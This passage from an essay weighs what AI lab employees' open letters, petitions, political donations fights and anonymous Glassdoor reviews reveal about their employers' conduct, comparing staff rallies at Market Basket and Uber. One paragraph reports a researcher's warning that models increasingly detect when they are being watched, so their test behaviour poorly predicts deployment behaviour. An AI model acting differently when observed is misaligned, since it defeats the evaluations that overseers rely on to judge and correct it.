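Some employees stay and object in public. The largest group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signers from AI companies soon after its launch in July. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Stan (2026) makes clear in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down but were not yet asking anyone to use it.

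Signing took little courage at OpenAI and Anthropic, because employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their companies. Both companies officially endorsed the statement, and the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, but he argued in an interview that developers might need to slow down. He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, Axios (2026) reported.

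Employees don't seem to have felt much pressure to sign either. Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the 2023 letter, but only 3.3% of its staff had signed this one by the first evening, compared with 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays these figures, which use staff counts from LinkedIn. The number of signers from OpenAI eventually reached 394, reportedly, which is still under 4%. With so little to gain or lose, most of the signers probably meant it. But they were giving an opinion on AI policy, and someone can want the world to be able to slow AI down whether or not their own leaders are honest.

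The list of signers shows how little a signature reveals about a lab. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes Amodei and also Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest less than two months later. It also includes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn. An outsider could not have told from the signatures which of the four would soon be in open conflict with their employer.

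On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, according to the same copy. This is odd because their employers supported the statement. They may have feared their managers, wanted to avoid abuse online, or signed before they knew what their employer would do.

The comments that 76 signers added are better evidence than the signatures, because some of these signers went further than their employers had. OpenAI's official view was only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it down. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that people might urgently want a coordinated slowdown soon, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world was in a "deadly race". These are statements against interest, meaning they could harm the people who make them, since a ban would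 presumably destroy much of the value of an AI researcher's shares. They are good evidence that Carroll and Gao are worried, but their worry is more about the whole industry than about OpenAI's conduct.

### Objecting to the employer's own plans

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including some at DeepMind, took a greater risk by demanding that the company reject a deal that would let the US military use its Gemini models in classified operations. Directors and vice-presidents were among those who signed the petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nusca (2026) in *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury*. Two months earlier, current and former staff at Google and OpenAI had jointly petitioned against the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight (Lee, 2026).

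The 600 opposed something their own company was negotiating, unlike the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. Directors and vice-presidents also had more to lose than junior engineers, since the chief executive can easily pass over a senior manager for promotion. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that they cared about the issue.

The petition is less clear evidence about Google's conduct. The staff objected to a contract that Google had not hidden from them, and Google had reportedly proposed terms to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control. The Pentagon preferred to allow "all lawful uses". Someone who opposes all military work would sign even if Google's leaders had been perfectly candid. The company's response is better evidence. In 2018, staff persuaded Google to abandon a Pentagon programme that used its AI in drone operations. If managers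 now punished the signers, or told them that the contract contained limits it did not have, that would be direct evidence of bad conduct.

OpenAI staff objected to the politics of the company's president, Greg Brockman, but for months outsiders saw only part of their opposition. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. The super PAC had announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

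Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to report on the dispute for Semafor in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. On 1 June Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, previewed for employees a blog post about the company's political position. OpenAI wrote in the published version that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more.

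Brockman's message is a fairly informative defence. He gave the amount of the donation, which anyone can compare with the super PAC's public filings. He also admitted that the donation had harmed the company, though he expressed regret for the distraction and not for the donation itself. His earlier statement that he gave the money in a personal capacity is harder to check because it depends on his motives.

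Brockman never announced his decision publicly, and the press reported it only at the end of September. OpenAI employees' public statements in June revealed little of an argument that, according to Semafor, they were winning. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That is less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans gave, but the employees were spending their own money to oppose a cause their president had funded, which is harder than signing a petition he could have signed too. The Guardrails Alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. It has an interest in saying so, but his own message also mentioned the effect on staff.

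The dispute is mixed evidence about OpenAI's conduct. Many employees thought their president was working against regulation the public needed, but they were able to tell him so, and he gave way.

### Doubts about the strongest models

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

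No one could have identified these employees as doubters from a retention rate. But "many" is vague. The two companies had about 16,000 employees between them, according to the July LinkedIn figures, so the word could mean fifty people or five thousand. The sources were anonymous, and some were outside the companies. Still, two dozen people who broadly agree are harder to dismiss than one, especially since employees who talk to reporters without permission may lose their jobs.

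The sources' claims also differ in how much they would hurt the companies. Saying that a lab's model is too powerful to release makes the lab sound dangerous, but also far ahead of its competitors, which investors may like. The complaint that executives are out of touch has no such appeal, so it is more clearly against the interest of staff who own shares. It also concerns conduct directly, but it is the hardest claim to check because the sources gave no example of an executive ignoring a warning.

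Staff doubts about a model don't prove that the leaders have behaved badly, either. If staff think a model is unsafe and the company holds it back, the leaders may be listening to them. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "hold back even when it costs us". An outsider should be more worried if a company releases a model that its testers still think is unsafe, or tells the public that the testers are satisfied when they aren't.

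A few employees have expressed similar fears under their own names. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam warned that models were getting better at detecting when people were watching them, which makes their behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Both know the subject first-hand, and other researchers can test Selsam's claim. Hubinger was quoting an essay by his boss, Amodei, so he was not defying him, but he was admitting that his own team might fail at its job, which few managers do in public without good reason.

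### Why stay at a lab you distrust?

An employee with doubts like these may stay because they hope to change what the lab does. Kokotajlo tried this at OpenAI, telling Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed, and Kokotajlo resigned the following April. Until then, anyone counting loyal employees would have included him. When he later explained his resignation in public, he hoped his former colleagues would keep pushing for transparency from the inside, and he did not urge them to resign too.

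Staff who want influence also have a reason to keep quiet in public. If Achiam is right that product teams avoid safety researchers who might denounce them, a researcher who hopes to stop a bad launch has to look trustworthy to the people planning it. The employees with the most influence may therefore be among the quietest, even if they are very worried.

Another reason to stay is the fear that someone less careful would take over the job. If a safety reviewer catches eight out of ten serious faults in new models and a replacement would catch only five, the reviewer's resignation lets three more through. The argument is weaker for a researcher whose work makes models more powerful. If that researcher is easy to replace, resigning does little good, but if not, resigning would slow the lab down, which many worried employees say they want.

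They may also see no better place to go. Gao wrote that no company was willing to stop on its own. Someone who believes this may expect that resigning would move the work to another lab without reducing the danger. Researchers who left the labs would also usually have less access to the newest models, so they might understand the risks less well.

All of these reasons are convenient for people who are also paid a lot to stay. An employee with $10 million in unsold shares has a strong incentive to believe that the lab would be worse without them, and may sincerely believe it. Outsiders can't verify the employee's motives, but they can ask what the employee has done with their influence. Someone who can name a launch they delayed or a policy they changed has a much better case than someone who, after five years, still only expects to make a difference. Either way, staying doesn't show that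 they approve of what the lab does.

### When a lab puts up with its critics

How a lab treats staff who object is part of its conduct, so employees who criticise it openly and keep their jobs are evidence in its favour, even if what they say counts against it. In an invented example, a named critic has a 95% chance of keeping the job for another year if the lab's conduct is good and a 70% chance if it is bad. If the critic keeps the job, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, which raises an observer's belief in good conduct from 50% to 58%. If the critic loses it, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.30, or one sixth, which lowers the belief from 50% to 14%. About six critics would have to keep their jobs to offset one who loses theirs.

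Public criticism by current staff is evidence that a lab tolerates dissent only if its leaders might want to punish that criticism. Anthropic gets little credit for tolerating Hubinger when he repeats Amodei's own warning. It gets more for keeping him after he publicly agreed with Coxon's attack on AI labs in general, and would get more still for keeping an employee who accused Anthropic by name of breaking a specific promise. Dismissing a famous researcher would cause a scandal, so a lab's treatment of a junior engineer who complains is better evidence than its treatment of someone famous.

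A lab that tolerates dissent can easily look worse than one that suppresses it. If 20 people at one lab are worried and half of them feel able to say so, while 60 at another are worried but only two dare to speak, the public hears ten complaints about the first lab and two about the second. A journalist who ranked the labs by complaints would rate the second higher, although it has three times as many worried employees and treats them worse. It would be better to compare the labs by what happened to the twelve who spoke.

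## Have staff who rallied to a boss at other companies been right about him?

Before OpenAI's employees demanded their dismissed chief executive's return, workers at Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, had done the same in 2014, as had employees of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017. Enough has since emerged about both bosses to compare their conduct with what their staff wanted. Market Basket's workers risked much more than Uber's, since many gave up wages while Uber's employees only had to fill in a form.

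### Market Basket's walkout

Arthur T. Demoulas ran Market Basket from 2008, while two branches of his family fought over who controlled it. In June 2014 a relative changed sides, and the rival branch used its new majority to dismiss him. The directors cited his "failure to provide information to the Board" and his failure to meet its members when they asked, according to *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), a Delaware court ruling on a later dispute. The charge against Sam Altman was also about candour towards the board.

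Market Basket's staff had far more chance than OpenAI's to learn what their boss's critics said. A year before Demoulas was dismissed, WBUR (2013) reported that relatives had accused him in court papers of directing money to his family's real estate businesses. Supermarket News reported that the lawsuit also accused him of withholding information from directors and spending wastefully. Employees still went to a board meeting that summer to speak in his favour.

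An older lawsuit concerned the employees' profit-sharing plan, which Demoulas's father had started in 1963. By 1991 the plan held an estimated $79 million for 1,826 people, or about $43,000 each. The rival branch of the family sued father and son, who were both trustees, for lending the plan's money to friends and business associates, and the parties settled (MIT Sloan, 2024). So the staff had a financial stake in the company, but not shares whose price depended on who ran it.

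The protest reached every level of the company. Kochan (2014), in *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers*, describes executives, store managers, clerks and warehouse workers standing together outside the stores of the 25,000-employee chain. Boston 25 News recalled that hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers refused to deliver fresh food, and that customers joined a boycott. Nilsen, in *Market Basket Managers*, reports that managers and assistant managers from 68 of the 71 stores threatened to resign at once unless the company restored Demoulas "with full authority".

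Benton Killen, who packed orders in the warehouse, had gone three weeks without pay by 7 August. He told GBH (*Market Basket protesters optimistic even without paychecks*, 2014) that he would have to use his savings when the mortgage fell due, but that he expected to make up the money in overtime afterwards. At an invented wage of $900 a week, the full six weeks without pay would have cost him $5,400. If he thought there was an even chance of winning, and that overtime would then repay it all, his expected loss was $2,700, plus the risk of losing his job. OnLabor's *A Backgrounder* reports that the company warned employees to return to work or be fired.

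A Market Basket worker who stayed out lost that week's pay whether or not he admired Demoulas, so someone who didn't care who ran the company had good reason to go back to work. The walkout was therefore much closer to a costly signal than the conditional threat in OpenAI's letter was.

Some employees lost wages regardless of what they thought of Demoulas, so those losses don't show support for him. With sales down 90% or more at many stores, the company stopped scheduling part-time staff, as NECN's *Market Basket Cutting All Part-Time Hours Sunday* reported. At the Londonderry store in New Hampshire, 470 of nearly 600 employees worked part-time, according to NHPR (2014). OnLabor found that most part-timers who lost their hours kept picketing, which is stronger evidence of support, although they no longer had a shift to give up.

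### Were the strikers right?

The staff won in August 2014, when Demoulas and his three sisters agreed to buy out their cousins for $1.6 billion and he returned as chief executive.

The strikers were right about him as a manager. Over the next decade the chain grew from 71 stores to 90, with almost $8 billion in annual revenue, and kept its profit sharing. In 2024 Steve Collins, a director who later voted to dismiss him, gave him an A for running the business and a D for his handling of the family, including communication and the choice of a successor.

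The board's charge against Demoulas was largely true, and the staff who rallied to him had not shown otherwise. He admitted at a trial years later that he had not given the 2014 directors the information they wanted. Many of his supporters may not have minded. The managers who demanded his return "with full authority" were asking for the arrangement the directors objected to.

He went on treating directors the same way. He told them in 2012 that there was "only one boss in the company", and he made the same point in his notes for a meeting in January 2025. By then his sisters had appointed outside directors, who asked him to provide budgets, seek approval before committing to any project above $10 million, and let them hear from other executives. Laster found that he made no meaningful effort to comply.

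In May 2025 the directors suspended him and several allies, alleging that he was planning another work stoppage, which they called "improper retaliation" for their oversight (Michigan Public). They dismissed him in September, after their law firm interviewed 24 current and former employees and concluded that he had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" the plan. The firm also represented the directors in court, so its report is not independent evidence.

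The court's findings are stronger evidence. In April 2026 Laster ruled that the directors had acted in good faith, and called Demoulas "an excellent operator, but an imperious leader". The judge also disbelieved parts of Demoulas's testimony, including his explanation for not disclosing the temporary phones he had used to talk to suspended colleagues. But Delaware judges defer heavily to boards, and the case did not address whether the 2014 strikers had been right. Demoulas still calls his removal unjust, though he decided not to appeal, according to Boston 25 News.

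The ruling also makes the walkout weaker evidence of what individual workers thought. Demoulas denied any part in it, but Laster found that he had led it. Before his dismissal, Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other branch fired him. During the strike a dismissed supervisor, Steve Paulenka, told PBS's *Bare shelves for Market Basket as employees and shoppers unite* that "we are not coming back until the boss says come back". A warehouse worker whose supervisors had walked out may have been following them, even though he lost wages by striking.

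No such walkout followed in 2025, although Demoulas's supporters tried to rouse the staff. Dismissed managers defended him in GBH's *Without Artie T., Market Basket executives fear a culture shift* (2025), and two of his lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties. Two supporters at headquarters found the mood there confusing and stressful (Chesto, *What's happening inside Market Basket?*, 2025). The directors had feared a rally, so its absence is informative, but it has more than one explanation. They had suspended the people most able to organise one, and some workers may have been afraid. The board also promised to keep profit sharing. If that promise kept people at work, many of the 2014 strikers had probably been defending their terms of employment more than Demoulas himself.

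The staff may yet prove right that Market Basket needed the boss they rallied to. In April 2026 the board named Chuck Casassa, who had started as a teenage bagger in 1976, as president, but it had not chosen a permanent chief executive. Some shoppers had noticed higher prices, according to the Concord Monitor's *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president* (2026).

### Uber's petition

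Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 after five shareholders demanded it. Four months earlier, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, wrote publicly that her manager had propositioned her and that the company had protected him. Uber hired two law firms. One examined 215 complaints about harassment, bullying and other misconduct, and Uber dismissed 20 employees. The other, led by the former US attorney general Eric Holder, recommended among other changes that the board reassign some of Kalanick's responsibilities. BGR's *Over 1,000 Uber Employees Want Travis Kalanick Back* noted that critics also accused Uber of ordering thousands of fake rides from its rival Lyft.

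Within days of Travis Kalanick's resignation as Uber's chief executive, more than 1,100 employees asked the board to bring him back "in an operational role". Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return* printed their letter. They signed it in under twelve hours and made up nearly 10% of the staff, not counting drivers. The letter's author wrote that most employees had not yet seen it, so those who didn't sign can't be counted as opponents.

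Signing the letter took a few minutes, and reports differ on how private it was. Axios reported that employees logged in to a shared document with their Uber credentials, while The Drive's *Uber Employees Start Petition to Reinstate Travis Kalanick* described an anonymous form. TechSpot's *Over 1000 Uber employees sign petition* adds that managers circulated the letter, which could have put some pressure on their teams. But nine in ten employees didn't sign, so nobody stood out by not signing, and most of those who did sign probably meant it.

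Many of Uber's office staff held stock, which they could not sell on an exchange until 2019. Employees who thought Kalanick would make the stock more valuable had a selfish reason to sign. But the shareholders who forced him out owned far more of the company and evidently thought it would do better without him. Uber's staff therefore had a less clear financial reason to sign than staff at OpenAI, where the boss's dismissal had put an imminent share sale in doubt.

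The signers conceded that "Travis is flawed, as we all are" and predicted that he could "evolve into the leader we need", but they didn't claim that Kalanick had behaved well. Jenkins (2017) reported in *‘Nobody Cares About Uber More’* that some current and former employees also defended him under their own names. Most could truthfully say that they had never seen any harassment, because even a serious problem may directly affect only a small share of a large workforce. Fowler, who had seen it, had already left Uber, so she could not have signed or refused.

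Later findings supported the critics. In November 2017 Uber admitted that hackers had stolen data on 57 million riders and drivers a year earlier, and that it had paid the hackers and kept the theft secret. Kalanick had reportedly known for most of that year. In 2019 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said it had found reasonable cause to believe that Uber had permitted a culture of sexual harassment and retaliation, and Uber paid $4.4 million to settle. Since the board never reinstated Kalanick, nobody can say whether he would have evolved.

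### What the cost of loyalty adds

| | Market Basket, 2014 | Uber, 2017 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | managers at 68 of 71 stores, and hundreds of warehouse staff and drivers | nearly 10% of staff | 97% of staff |
| Cost to those who did | up to six weeks' pay | a few minutes | little unless they later resigned |
| Main accusation | withholding information from the board | tolerating a bad culture | lack of candour with the board |
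| Had staff heard details? | yes, for a year | yes, for months | hardly any |
| Did the boss return? | yes | no | yes |

A warehouse worker's lost wages are stronger evidence that he wanted his boss back than an Uber employee's signature is. Neither is much evidence about whether the accusation was true, because a worker can care enough to give up pay without knowing what happened. Killen could judge whether Demoulas paid him fairly, but he knew no more about what went on in the boardroom than an OpenAI engineer knew about OpenAI's.

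Two chosen cases can't show how often loyal staff are right. Journalists covered Market Basket and Uber because the protests were large and the bosses well known. To estimate that rate, a researcher would have to list every chief executive dismissed over some period, including those whose staff didn't protest, record which of them the staff supported, and find out which had behaved badly.

### When staff don't have to give their names

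Researchers have studied anonymous opinions on a much larger scale using Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees of thousands of companies review their employers. In *Tone at the Bottom*, published in *Management Science* in 2022, Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang asked whether the wording of these reviews could reveal the risk of corporate misconduct.

The researchers used statistical methods to build a measure from language that separated companies with a lot of recorded misconduct from those with little. The measure improved predictions for cases not used to build it, even after they allowed for a company's size, performance, industry, past violations and press coverage. It was also associated with later whistleblower complaints, which is useful because official records show only the misconduct that the authorities caught.

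Reviews can improve predictions of lawbreaking without proving that any one company will break the law. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 companies will break the law, and the reviews flag 60 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900. Only 60 of the 240 flagged companies, or 25%, will break the law, which is still well above the 10% rate among all 1,000.

Employees can say things in anonymous reviews that they would leave out of a public letter, because they have less to fear from the boss and gain nothing by pleasing colleagues. Former employees can write reviews too. Reviewers also write at different times, usually without seeing a list of their colleagues' names, so their opinions should be less correlated than signatures gathered overnight. An employee with shares still has a reason to protect the company's reputation, but one review will hardly affect the share price.

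*What Do Employees Know?* (2020), a study by Kelly Huang, Meng Li and Stanimir Markov, supports the idea that employees know things outsiders don't. They analysed nearly 150,000 Glassdoor predictions of how employers' business would do over the next six months. The average prediction helped to forecast later performance, and it forecast bad news better than good. It was more informative when it came from a larger and more varied group of employees, so relying on a handful of reviews is risky. The predictions were also about business prospects, not conduct.

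Employees choose whether to post reviews, which distorts the results. If 20% of a lab's staff are unhappy and unhappy people are three times as likely to post, 43% of its reviews will be negative. At a lab where 40% are unhappy, the figure will be 67%. Both labs look worse than they are, but the one with more unhappy staff still ranks lower. The ranking can be wrong too if people's reasons for posting differ between workplaces. Ioana Marinescu and colleagues compared voluntary Glassdoor reviews with ones that users had an incentive to write, and found that industries ranked differently in the two groups.

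Employers can also plant reviews or press contented staff to write them. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal found more than 400 companies with unusually large one-month jumps in Glassdoor reviews, and most of the jumps were disproportionately positive. A small number of arranged reviews could mislead a reader. Suppose the worse of the two imaginary labs has 30 reviews, 20 of them negative. If its managers arrange 20 positive ones, the negative share falls from 67% to 40%, and the lab looks better than the other one. A sudden burst of praise should therefore count for little, especially after a scandal.

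A young lab may have too few employee reviews to learn much from, even if all of them are honest. If two equally good labs had 30 reviews each, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 43% against 67% about one time in fifteen. If one in ten of Anthropic's 85 employees had posted a review at the start of 2023, there would have been eight or nine. Most reviewers write about pay, hours and managers. The few who could describe a skipped safety review may work on a team so small that colleagues would recognise them from the details, even in an anonymous post.
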